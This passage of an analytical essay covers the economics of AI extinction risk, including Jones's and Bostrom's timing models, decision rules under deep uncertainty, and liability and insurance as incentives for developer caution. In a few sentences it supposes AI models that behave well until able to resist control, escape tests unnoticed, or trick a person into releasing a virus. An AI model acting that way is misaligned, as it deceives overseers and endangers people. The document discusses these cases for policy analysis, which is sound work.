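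| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% | Stop at once |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% | Stop at once |

The last column follows from the same rule. At a yearly risk of 2 per cent, g/δ is 5, and a year of life is already worth more than that. The cutoff is about 1.7 per cent a year, so someone with logarithmic utility would run AI for 40 years at a yearly risk of 1 per cent but would not run it at all at 2 per cent. Jones calls both figures "completely made up". No expert could distinguish a 1 per cent risk from a 2 per cent risk, so the model is a poor guide to how long anyone should use AI.

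### Why risk aversion matters so much

With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. With a risk aversion of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being has a ceiling. On Jones's figures, life today scores 6 and the ceiling is 7. A gain of at most one sixth justifies only a small risk of losing that life.

Jones prefers values above 1, in line with much of economics. He finds logarithmic utility unappealing because it implies that people would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Ordinary experience also gives his choice some support, since a billionaire doesn't seem to enjoy life several times as much as a comfortable teacher. But it is hard to be sure what people would do with 55 times today's wealth and technologies that nobody has invented.

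### What longer lives change

AI could also give people more years to live. In Jones's second model, using AI carries a single risk of extinction, which society faces at once, and the alternative is never to use it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. With a risk aversion of 2, his formula gives these values for the future, per person alive at the start:

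| Future | Value in years of today's consumption | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 325 | – |
| AI raises growth to 10% | 342 | 4.9% |
| AI makes consumption infinite at once | 350 | 7.1% |
| AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate | 458 | 29% |

At the highest acceptable risk, the gamble is worth exactly as much as doing without AI. In the last row, for example, a 71 per cent chance of 458 is worth 325. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy to 200 years, which matters much more than infinite wealth because the limit on how good a year can be doesn't apply to adding years.

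Jones finds that if AI only makes people richer, someone who cares more about the distant future will accept less risk. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90 per cent, because many later generations would live longer too. In a simpler example, doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the number of people alive at any time, so a planner who just adds up well-being would accept a 50 per cent chance of extinction to achieve it.

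That conclusion depends on an assumption that many people reject. Jones's planner treats the certain death of 10 per cent of the population as no worse than a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies, because each person's chance of dying is the same. But in the first case the survivors can have children, rebuild and remember the dead. Jones acknowledges that people who consider extinction worse would accept less risk than his model allows.

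The second model also offers only a choice between AI now and no AI ever. Jones notes that it may be best to wait until safety work has lowered the risk. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to include the option of a pause. A correction to his code in August 2025 showed that pausing is best under some assumptions.

### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that someone will build advanced AI and asks how much is worth spending to make it less dangerous. If a life is worth $10 million, a person should pay up to $100,000 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of dying. That is more than annual GDP per person, which is about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, it comes to roughly 5 per cent of GDP a year. The United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in the Covid-19 pandemic to limit a disease that killed about 0.3 per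 cent of people.

This sum is what removing the whole risk would be worth, so Jones also has to assume how much of the risk spending would remove. In his baseline, the risk of extinction is 1 per cent over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He gives no weight to future generations. On these assumptions, he concludes that society should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for a decade.

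If the risk is only 0.5 per cent, the best level of spending falls to 8.3 per cent. It is 5.9 per cent if spending can remove only a fifth of the danger, and 29.5 per cent if people also value the lives of their children and grandchildren, according to *Preventing the terminator scenario* by the investment writer Klement. Jones also ran simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. The best level of spending averaged above 8 per cent and was at least 1 per cent in most cases. Spending nothing was best when the risk was low and the money did little to reduce it.

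The baseline answer seems too high, given Jones's own assumptions. Spending a year's GDP would lower the risk from 1 to 0.75 per cent. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000 a person, but it would cost $85,000 a person. The March 2025 version of the model appears to compare the benefit with only one year's lost consumption, although the spending lasts for ten years.

Jones's rule of thumb doesn't have this problem. Spending 1 per cent of GDP a year for ten years would cost about $8,500 a person, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by at least 0.085 percentage points, for example from 1 per cent to 0.915 per cent. That is a small reduction if the risk is anywhere near as large as many AI researchers believe. But nobody knows how much safety that money would buy, and Jones told Stanford's Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

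### Whose lives count?

These calculations give different answers if they include people who don't exist yet. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, counted everyone who might ever live. He calculated that if each star in our local supercluster of galaxies could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling those stars would prevent more than ten trillion lives.

Bostrom concluded from this that safety should come before speed, although the argument seems to overwhelmingly favour speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay would use up only a tiny part of the future, while extinction would destroy all of it. Since one per cent of a billion years is ten million years, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He wrote that people who want to maximise total well-being should make reducing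 this risk their overriding goal.

His 2026 paper counts only people who are alive now. Without superintelligence they will all die, after another 40 years on average, so he compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. He assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching at once is then better than never launching if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the chance that everyone dies, and this holds for any risk below 97 per cent.

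If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33 per cent. Both figures come from comparing launching now with never launching, so neither is an argument against a short delay.

Bostrom didn't change his mind about the facts between the two papers. In 2003 he already noted that someone who cares only about existing people should give more weight to speed, because those people need the technology before they die. He says at the start of the new paper that he has left the interests of future generations for later work, and that the best timing overall would have to account for them.

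### How long is it worth waiting?

Both models in *The A.I. Dilemma* treat the danger as fixed, but Amodei objects to seeing AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" whose odds nobody can change. If safety work lowers the risk, the question is when to stop waiting. These are some of the best waiting times in the 2026 paper for people alive now:

| Share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
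|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waits are short at the top because waiting achieves little, and fairly short at the bottom because the danger soon becomes small. Suppose the starting risk is 20 per cent and safety work removes a tenth of it each year. Waiting one year raises the chance of a successful launch from 80 to 82 per cent, a relative gain of 2.5 per cent. In the model, people have 40 years left on average, and 2.5 per cent of them die each year. The gain and the loss are about equal, so waiting is worthwhile for only a few months.

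The example's death rate of 2.5 per cent a year is too high for a short delay. The actual rate is about 0.8 per cent of the world's population a year, or 170,000 people a day, because most people alive today are young or middle-aged. At that rate, the best wait in this example would be several years instead of eight months.

Someone who shared the priorities of *Astronomical Waste* would wait far longer. If lowering the risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of ten million years, a one-year delay is justified as long as it lowers the risk by more than one part in a billion. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and safety work removes a tenth of what remains each year, it would take about 160 years before another year of work achieved less than that, leaving aside other threats to humanity in the meantime. With the same facts, counting future generations changes the answer from months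 or years to more than a century.

The two views agree more when waiting does little for safety. If another year wouldn't lower the risk, people who count future generations would have no more reason to wait than people who don't. So it matters a lot whether researchers can use extra time to make AI safer.

People who care only about those now alive can still disagree about how to value future years of life. If a year of life counts for 3 per cent less for each year it lies in the future, centuries of extra life lose most of their value. With a starting risk of 50 per cent and no safety progress, this discount changes the advice from launching superintelligence now to never launching it. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the advice is to launch now again.

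Bostrom's preferred strategy is to develop the technology quickly, then pause before using it widely. He expects researchers to learn fastest when they can study the finished system. In one scenario, safety work removes risk at 70 per cent a year for the first few months, 25 per cent for the next year and 5 per cent for several years after that. With a starting risk of 20 per cent, the best pause is about 16 months. Those rates are guesses. The strategy also requires developers to stop just when the reward for going ahead is greatest, and to keep a dangerous system under control while they study it. Amodei would rather slow down earlier, because he thinks researchers can already learn a great deal from today's models.

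### Who agreed to the risk?

The comparison with surgery leaves out consent. A heart patient can refuse an operation, but nobody could refuse the risk of extinction from AI. A surgeon who operated on a thousand people against their will couldn't justify it by showing that their average life expectancy had gone up.

An average also hides conflicts between the people it covers. Suppose superintelligence would add 20 years to everyone's life. Someone with five years left would gain from an immediate launch at any risk below 80 per cent, but someone with 60 years left would gain only at a risk below 25 per cent. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor have reason to want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable do. He argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour speed.

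Jones likewise finds that poor people should accept more danger than rich people for the same growth in their incomes. But in his model, everyone gets the same growth. If the profits from AI went mostly to shareholders in a few countries, poor people elsewhere would bear the full risk of extinction for a small part of the gain.

Many people also want things that a count of life-years leaves out. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader pointed out that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for one's children favours waiting, while concern for elderly parents favours speed.

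The people making the decisions may not have typical attitudes to risk. In slides from November 2025, after presenting the result that logarithmic utility justifies a 33 per cent risk, Jones asked whether entrepreneurs might not be very risk averse. If so, a founder could sincerely believe that a gamble was good for humanity when most people would turn it down. Häggström, who is 58, complains in *Full speed ahead* that whether he lives to 65 or dies in an AI catastrophe depends more on Amodei than on almost anyone else.

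Delay imposes risks without consent too, since a patient who dies waiting for a cure didn't choose to wait. Requiring everyone's agreement would rule out both going ahead and holding back. A fairer test is whether the people affected have some say in the decision. Amodei accepts that society must have a say, and argues for pacing partly because the public needs time to debate. A law passed by Congress would give American voters more of a say than a decision by a company's board, but people in other countries would face the same danger without a vote.

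## How should a government decide when the odds are unknown?

Legislators who vote on the pace of AI have to choose without knowing how dangerous it is. Jones's calculation has limited use here, because his answer reverses if the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1. Decision theorists have other methods for problems where nobody can give a reliable probability.

### From risk to deep uncertainty

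Suppose an urn contains 250 balls, and a player wins $1,000 by drawing a blue one and loses $1,000 by drawing a green one. If she knows that 150 are blue, she faces a risk, and can calculate her chance of winning as 60 per cent. If she doesn't know the mix, she faces Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, who drew the distinction in 1921. She knows the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them.

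Milton Friedman denied that the distinction between risk and uncertainty was valid, because people's choices can be treated as if they rested on probabilities. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, replies that one could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, but that doesn't mean anyone knows the real odds. He accepts that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare. More often, regulators can put a probability within a range, such as 1 to 5 per cent, but can't narrow it further.

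Deep uncertainty is broader. According to RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, it exists when experts or stakeholders don't know, or can't agree on, how a system works, how likely the outcomes are or how to value them. In the urn game, for example, the players might disagree about whether the colour of the ball decides the prize.

Experts disagree about frontier AI in all three ways. AI Impacts, a group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asked them how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. It carried out the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median answer of 10 per cent and a mean of 18 per cent for that round. A quarter of the researchers said 1 per cent or less and a quarter said 25 per cent or more. Hanania's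 *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

Even the individual answers may not be firm. The researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but did not give them an even chance of automating every occupation until 2098, although occupations consist of tasks. Only about a tenth of those invited replied, and the sample probably includes too few people from frontier companies. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, calls a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate". He also says that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

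Experts also disagree about how a catastrophe would happen, and more surveys wouldn't settle that dispute. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project finds it easy to imagine a much smarter AI tricking a person into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, thinks such an attempt would probably fail because so many delicate steps have to go right.

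Forecasts also depend on the policies forecasters expect. A comment on Hanania's essay points out that some optimists may be assuming governments will regulate AI. If a government cited their low estimates as a reason not to regulate, it would remove one of the grounds for those estimates.

The disagreement about values is just as wide. Bostrom's two papers show that people who accept the same facts can favour waiting months or more than a century, depending on whether they count future generations.

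### What cautious optimism claims

Cautious optimism is the view that advanced AI can bring great benefits and be made acceptably safe, but only if developers take care that competition alone won't supply. It combines four claims, and evidence could count against each:

- **The benefits are large.** This would look doubtful if better models stopped producing better medicines or higher productivity.
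- **People can make advanced AI acceptably safe.** This would look doubtful if each new generation of models defeated the safeguards that worked on the last.
- **Extra time or care makes a substantial difference.** This would look doubtful if developers paused for safety work and learned little.
- **Competition won't supply that care.** This would look doubtful if developers kept up costly safeguards for years while less careful rivals took their customers.

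The last claim has the best support so far, since Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because of competitors. The claim about extra time is the least tested, because the pauses of 2026 were short and nobody has measured what researchers learned from them. Deciding what "acceptably" means also requires a value judgement that no experiment can settle. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved the question of how to set limits on acceptable risk that reflect actual harm.

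Hassabis recommends cautious optimism because both the uncertainty and the stakes are high. Those are reasons for caution, but optimism needs separate evidence, because someone who doesn't know the odds has no grounds for believing they are good.

A position halfway between the extremes isn't safer just because it is halfway. If one engineer says a bridge can carry 10 tonnes and another says 40, a 25-tonne lorry can cross safely only if the second engineer is roughly right. Similarly, pacing is a good policy if AI needs more time to become safe, but a poor one if AI is already safe or can't be made safe.

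### Racing, pacing and stopping compared

The table below shows how much each of three policies would be worth to a country in four possible situations. The numbers are invented and serve only to show how different decision rules work.

| Situation | Race | Pace | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is safe at any speed | 100 | 90 | 30 |
| AI is safe only with more time | 0 | 80 | 30 |
| AI is unsafe whatever anyone does | 0 | 0 | 30 |
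| A reckless rival overtakes anyone who slows down | 70 | 20 | 10 |

One rule, maximin, is to choose the policy with the best worst case. Racing and pacing can both end at 0, while stopping never yields less than 10, so a government that follows maximin chooses to stop.

Another rule, minimax regret, compares each policy with the best one for the situation. If AI turns out to be safe at any speed, for example, a government that stopped gets 30 when it could have had 100, a regret of 70. The rule is to make the greatest possible regret as small as one can:

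| Situation | Regret from racing | Regret from pacing | Regret from stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe at any speed | 0 | 10 | 70 |
| Safe only with more time | 80 | 0 | 50 |
| Unsafe whatever anyone does | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Reckless rival | 0 | 50 | 60 |
| **Greatest regret** | **80** | **50** | **70** |

A government that follows minimax regret therefore paces. Neither rule uses probabilities. If the government does have probabilities, it can compare averages, and pacing then beats racing only if

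80 × P(safe only with more time) > 10 × P(safe at any speed) + 50 × P(reckless rival).

If AI is unsafe whatever anyone does, racing and pacing both have a payoff of 0, so the chance of that case does not affect the choice between them. Pacing can be better than racing only if there is some chance that extra time would make AI safe.

The government needn't know the exact odds to use this formula. If it is confident that the chance of AI being safe at any speed is at most 50 per cent and the chance of a reckless rival is at most 20 per cent, pacing beats racing as long as the chance that AI needs more time exceeds about 19 per cent. Sunstein recommends this kind of breakeven analysis when regulators know only the limits of a probability.

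Sunstein rejects the rule of treating all situations as equally likely because it is arbitrary. The policy the rule favors can depend on how an analyst divides up the possibilities. With four situations, pacing averages 47.5, racing 42.5 and stopping 25. If the analyst counts a reckless company at home and a reckless company abroad as separate situations with the same payoffs, there are five situations, and racing averages 48 and pacing 42.

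The payoffs matter at least as much. Suppose racing when AI needs more time causes serious accidents but no lasting disaster, so its payoff is 40 instead of 0. Racing's greatest regret then falls to 40, below pacing's 50, so minimax regret favours racing. If the four situations are equally likely, racing also has the highest average payoff.

If the original figure is restored, but every 0 stands for human extinction and counts as −1,000, stopping has by far the smallest maximum regret. It also has a higher average than pacing if the chance that AI is unsafe whatever anyone does is above about 5.5 per cent, regardless of how likely the other situations are. The original table favours pacing partly because it scores disaster only 30 points below a world without advanced AI. People who want a permanent halt may simply disagree with that 30-point gap.

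### When the worst case should decide

Maximin can be a foolish rule. In the original table, a government that stops gives up 70 points if AI is safe at any speed, to guarantee at least 10 instead of risking 0. Sunstein discusses three conditions under which the philosopher John Rawls thought the rule made most sense: the person choosing can't rely on any probabilities, cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and would find the worst outcomes of the other choices almost impossible to accept.

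AI may meet the conditions about unknown probabilities and terrible outcomes, but most people care about the gains it could bring. Sunstein says that eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He proposes asking how much worse the worst case is under one policy than under another, and what a government would lose by avoiding it. Both questions can have answers even if nobody knows the odds.

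A government that always guarded against the worst case could also run out of money. If it faced ten possible catastrophes of unknown probability and spent everything preventing the first, it would have nothing left for the others, or for serious harms it knew were 90 per cent likely.

### Waiting in order to learn

All these rules treat the decision as final, but a government can often revise its choice later. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the value of being able to revise a choice when one of the options, such as building on wilderness, is irreversible.

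Suppose a dam would earn $10 million this decade. Over the following decades, it would earn another $60 million if the valley it floods has little ecological value, or lose $40 million if the valley's ecological value is high. The two are equally likely, and biologists will know which is true in ten years. Building now brings $10 million plus an average of $10 million later, or $20 million. Waiting is better, because the planner will then build only if the valley proves to have little ecological value, which is worth an average of half of $60 million, or $30 million.

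A planner who looked only at averages would value waiting at $10 million, the average later profit, and build at once. She would leave out the $20 million option value, which is the gain from delaying an irreversible choice until she knows more. Dixit and Pindyck used the same idea in 1994 to explain when a firm should put off building a factory, and Fisher (1997) showed in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that the two versions are mathematically equivalent.

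Option value doesn't always justify waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that an irreversible action can still be right. If the dam earned $25 million in the first decade, building now would bring $35 million, while waiting would still bring only $30 million. If the biologists learn nothing in ten years, waiting has no option value.

Sometimes people can learn only by going ahead. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the coast of California, where a company may have to drill to find out whether a field is worth developing. This strengthens the case for some drilling, but one or two exploratory wells may be enough.

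Researchers can study why an existing AI model misbehaves without building a stronger one, so waiting can help. But they can't fully discover how a stronger model behaves until it exists. Together, these facts favour small steps, with time to study each one, over a long halt or a sudden leap.

Waiting can also have irreversible effects. A country that falls behind may not be able to catch up, and a patient who dies during the delay can't benefit from a later cure. A government therefore has to compare the options it would keep by waiting with those it would lose.

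### How fast should a risky technology spread?

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies these ideas to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, a disaster happens at a random date, and some of the sectors that switched can't switch back. The more productive the technology has become by then, the more damage it does.

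In their example, the chance that a disaster will ever come starts at 20 per cent, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Each year without a disaster therefore lowers the chance that one will ever come. By Bayes' rule, that chance falls to about 8 per cent after 20 such years and 3 per cent after 40.

A sector should adopt the new technology when

gain this year > μ × λ × η × L.

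Here μ is the current chance that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is coming, η is the chance that the sector can't switch back, and L is the lasting loss if it can't. At the start, the first three multiply to 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.5 per cent, so the yearly gain must exceed 0.5 per cent of L. As years pass without a disaster, this threshold falls and the productivity advantage grows. Sectors where little can go wrong should therefore adopt first and the most dangerous ones last. Adoption should usually be slow at first and faster later.

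Surprisingly, the results imply that a technology that raises growth more can call for slower adoption. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises growth by 0.6 percentage points a year, but almost 60 if it raises growth by 1.8 points. One reason is that damage grows along with productivity. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, a yearly loss that grows at 2.6 per cent has a present value of about 71 times the first year's loss, compared with 500 times for one that grows at 3.8 per cent. The other reason is that when future output is worth so much, the loss from a short delay is small by comparison.

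This holds only if the damage from a disaster in a sector would exceed the value of what the new technology produces there. Where the damage would be smaller, faster growth favours faster adoption. Even in dangerous sectors, faster growth can favour faster adoption early on, because the technology gains a large productivity advantage sooner.

The 60-year figure shouldn't guide policy. It is high partly because 3.8 per cent growth is close to the discount rate. The model can't handle growth above the discount rate, which excludes the economic boom that many AI developers expect. The 20 per cent starting risk is simply twice the median in an earlier AI Impacts survey. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, and people in it learn at the same speed however widely they use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that if early use teaches people how to use the technology safely, trying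 it in a few sectors may be worthwhile.

The model concerns the use of AI, so it is more helpful for deciding whether hospitals or power grids should rely on AI than for deciding how quickly developers should train new systems. In the model, private firms adopt AI too fast because they ignore part of the damage to others. One remedy Acemoglu and Lensman examine is to let firms in low-risk sectors adopt AI freely but bar its use in the most dangerous sectors until it has proved fairly safe.

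### The precautionary principle

Many laws and treaties on health and the environment rely on a simpler idea that doesn't require a probability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes the Rio Declaration of 1992, which states that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This weak version of the precautionary principle rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing but doesn't require any particular action.

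Strong versions of the precautionary principle require regulation even if nobody can show that an activity is likely to do significant harm, and make those responsible for the activity prove that it is safe. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that such a principle "leads in no direction at all", because every course of action, including inaction, creates some risk. It would forbid developers to train a more capable model, since the model might be uncontrollable, but it would also forbid a halt, since that might result in deaths or let a reckless rival take the lead.

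People who invoke the strong principle avoid this contradiction only by ignoring some of the risks. Supporters of a halt tend to overlook the patients who might die waiting, and supporters of racing overlook the people an accident might kill.

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein defends two narrower versions of the precautionary principle. When a harm is irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, they should pay to keep open the option of preventing it later. When a catastrophe is possible, they should take special precautions against the worst case. One of his reasons, given in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), is that politicians may delay a precaution without justification when its costs are immediate and its benefits come much later.

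This version avoids paralysis if one course's worst outcome is much worse than the other's. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compares the possible errors in deciding whether to adopt a treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence. Wrongly carrying on could lead to human extinction, while countries that wrongly halt lose the benefits of AI and may fall behind those that ignore the treaty. Most people would consider extinction worse, but the difference might be less clear to someone who fears permanent rule by a dictator with superintelligence.

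The catastrophe must also be plausible, or the principle would justify precautions against anything imaginable. Philosophers have used maximin to argue against nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and Sunstein thinks both examples now look badly out of date. Supporters of caution about AI can point to agents that have already attacked other companies, but Larsen and Xing disagree about the step from such attacks to extinction.

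### Acting too early or too late

A government that waits for better evidence may get it too late to act. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge pointed out that a technology is easy to change when it is new, but nobody can foresee its harms at that stage. By the time the harms are clear, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

In 1900 a city could easily have limited where cars went, but few people foresaw suburbs where residents would need a car. AI could become hard to restrict in the same way, but more quickly. Once hospitals and banks have built their work around AI agents, a regulator can't withdraw an unsafe model without disrupting them.

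Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should build the capacity to regulate now, even if they don't yet know what rules they will need. Acting early can mean hiring people who understand frontier models and getting the right to inspect those models, without setting detailed technical rules that may soon be obsolete. This preparation will waste some salaries if AI turns out to be safe, but it will let the government act in weeks instead of years if AI turns out to be dangerous.

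### Rules that change with the evidence

Robust decision making, a method that RAND researcher Robert Lempert helped to develop, reverses the usual order of predicting the future and then looking for the policy that suits it best. Analysts start with a proposed policy and use computers to test it against a great many possible futures (Lempert, 2019, *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*). They then look for what the futures in which it fails have in common, and revise the policy to do better in them. The aim is a policy that works tolerably well across most plausible futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

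The invented table can show how this works. Pacing fails if a reckless rival overtakes or if AI is unsafe whatever anyone does. Suppose the government adds two rules. It will relax its limits if a rival with weaker safeguards comes within, say, three months of the lead, and it will stop development if safeguards fail on two successive generations of models. The rules will sometimes misfire, so the policy does slightly worse when AI needs more time:

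| Situation | Fixed pacing | Pacing with the two rules |
|---|---|---|
| Safe at any speed | 90 | 90 |
| Safe only with more time | 80 | 75 |
| Unsafe whatever anyone does | 0 | 20 |
| Reckless rival | 20 | 50 |

The greatest regret falls from 50 to 20. The worst-case payoff is now 20, which is better than the 10 from stopping, so the same policy is best under both maximin and minimax regret. Someone who thinks AI is probably unsafe and someone who mainly fears China could both support it without agreeing on the odds.

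These numbers are also invented, and they apply only if the warning comes in time. A model that behaved well until it was powerful enough to resist control might cause a catastrophe before any rule took effect. A rule that relaxes limits when a rival is catching up could also start the race it was meant to manage, as OpenAI's clause about rivals might. A government could reduce that danger by keeping some limits in place whatever a rival does.

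*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) likewise recommends conditional controls and regular revision, because sound policy can't depend on one forecast of progress to 2030. A useful rule of this kind names the evidence, the people who judge it and what happens next. A promise to "review safeguards as the technology develops" names none of these. Evidence for tightening a limit could include agents that escape from a test without the developer noticing, or a drop in how often monitors catch planted misbehaviour. Evidence for loosening it could include a fix that works on two generations of models in a row.

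Developers shouldn't be the only source of this evidence, because they profit when limits loosen. Regulators have the opposite bias, since the public blames them for accidents but rarely for benefits that never arrive. An expiry date on a limit can help, because regulators then have to justify renewing it. Reviews also have to be frequent enough to keep up with AI progress.

### What uncertainty can justify

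A government can't decide whether to race, pace or stop on the basis of uncertainty alone. People who argue that nobody has proved AI is dangerous make the same mistake as those who argue that nobody has proved it is safe. Both put the burden of proof on the other side and treat their preferred policy as free of risk.

Uncertainty strengthens the case for some measures. One is research into how models fail, since its results could change the decision. Others are independent testing, reports of serious incidents and the ability to halt a training run quickly. These measures cost little compared with a catastrophe or a long halt, and they are useful whether or not AI turns out to be safe.

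Slowing development means giving up more, so it needs stronger support. Its advocates have to give reasons to believe that extra time would make AI safer and that a less careful rival wouldn't take the lead. Justifying a permanent halt requires confidence that AI will stay unsafe however long people work on it, or the view that extinction is so bad that even a small chance of it outweighs the benefits. Justifying racing requires confidence that AI is already safe enough, or that a rival's victory would be worse than the accidents that haste might cause. These are claims about the world or about what matters, and not knowing the odds doesn't make any of them more likely to be true.

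## Which incentives make caution pay?

A government can get developers to keep to its preferred pace by ordering precautions or by making caution more profitable. Orders depend on how well officials know what to require. Incentives leave that choice to developers, who know their own systems better, but incentives can reward the wrong behaviour.

### Making developers pay for harm

Tort law determines when victims can recover their losses from whoever caused them. It rewards anything that lowers a company's expected damages, including precautions that no regulator has thought of. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) compares tort law with regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

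Developers usually know more about their models than officials do, which favours liability over regulation. Liability also tends to be cheaper to run, because courts act only after an accident. But victims may be unable to show which company's model helped an attacker, and a catastrophe could cost more than any company owns.

Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. The company can lose only what it is worth, so its expected liability is $100 million a year. A safeguard that halved the risk would be worth $500 million a year to society but only $50 million a year to the company, so the company would not pay $60 million a year for it.

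Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that once damages would bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to avoid causing more harm. The $100 billion figure is also optimistic, because much of a developer's value is future profit that investors would stop expecting after a catastrophe. If victims could prove their case only half the time, expected liability would fall to $50 million.

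Regulation and liability can compensate for each other's weaknesses. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) gives an example in which firms could each cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and a regulator who can't tell them apart must set one standard for all. Without liability, the best standard requires each firm to spend about $86 on care. If each firm has $80,000 and victims sue 90 per cent of the time, the best standard falls to $70, because the threat of lawsuits makes most firms spend more than that anyway. If each firm has $60,000 and victims sue only half the time, liability adds nothing and the best standard is $86 again.

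Frontier AI has risks at both ends of this range. A developer can pay for a data leak that costs its customers $50 million, so the threat of lawsuits can provide much of the incentive for caution. That threat is too weak for a trillion-dollar disaster, so a regulator has to set the safety standard almost as if developers could not be sued.

Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability, and Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but isn't enough on its own. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, law professor Weil (2024) rejects the view that tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil argues that liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people.

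### Negligence or strict liability?

A company usually pays for harm it causes only if it was negligent, meaning it took less than reasonable care, whereas under strict liability it pays for any harm it causes. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) shows that negligence can produce more care than strict liability when a company can't pay for all the harm.

Suppose the safeguard that halves the risk costs $80 million a year. Under strict liability, the developer won't buy it, because it reduces expected damages by only $50 million. Under negligence, if courts regard the safeguard as reasonable care, buying it removes the entire $100 million of expected liability, so the developer buys it.

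But under negligence, a developer that has bought the safeguard no longer pays for the risk that remains, so it has no reason to do less of the risky activity. Courts can judge whether a company tested a model properly, but they would find it much harder to judge how many models it should have trained, or how fast. Negligence can therefore encourage better testing but does little to encourage a slower pace, while strict liability encourages both, up to the limit of what the company can pay.

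Amodei prefers to apportion responsibility by fault. Geistfeld (2026) cautions in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability would duplicate insurance people already have. If a customer's health insurance covers an injury and the price of an AI product also includes cover for it, she pays twice. The extra safety might not be worth the extra cost. This objection is stronger for everyday accidents than for catastrophes, which could bankrupt the victims' insurers too.

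### Repairs for harms too large to pay

Compulsory insurance would make developers pay every year for a remote risk. If the developer in the example had to insure against the full $1 trillion and its insurer knew the risk, the premium would be at least $1 billion a year. Halving the risk would save about $500 million a year. According to Harvard College (2026), Weil's current proposal would require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities.

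But no private insurer could pay a $1 trillion claim, and a law that required less cover would solve only part of the problem. Insurers also have few past AI accidents to base premiums on. If they can't see how careful a developer is, they can't charge careful developers less, and the insured developer no longer has its own money at stake. Shavell notes that compulsory insurance can then make companies less careful, and that banning liability insurance might even work better.

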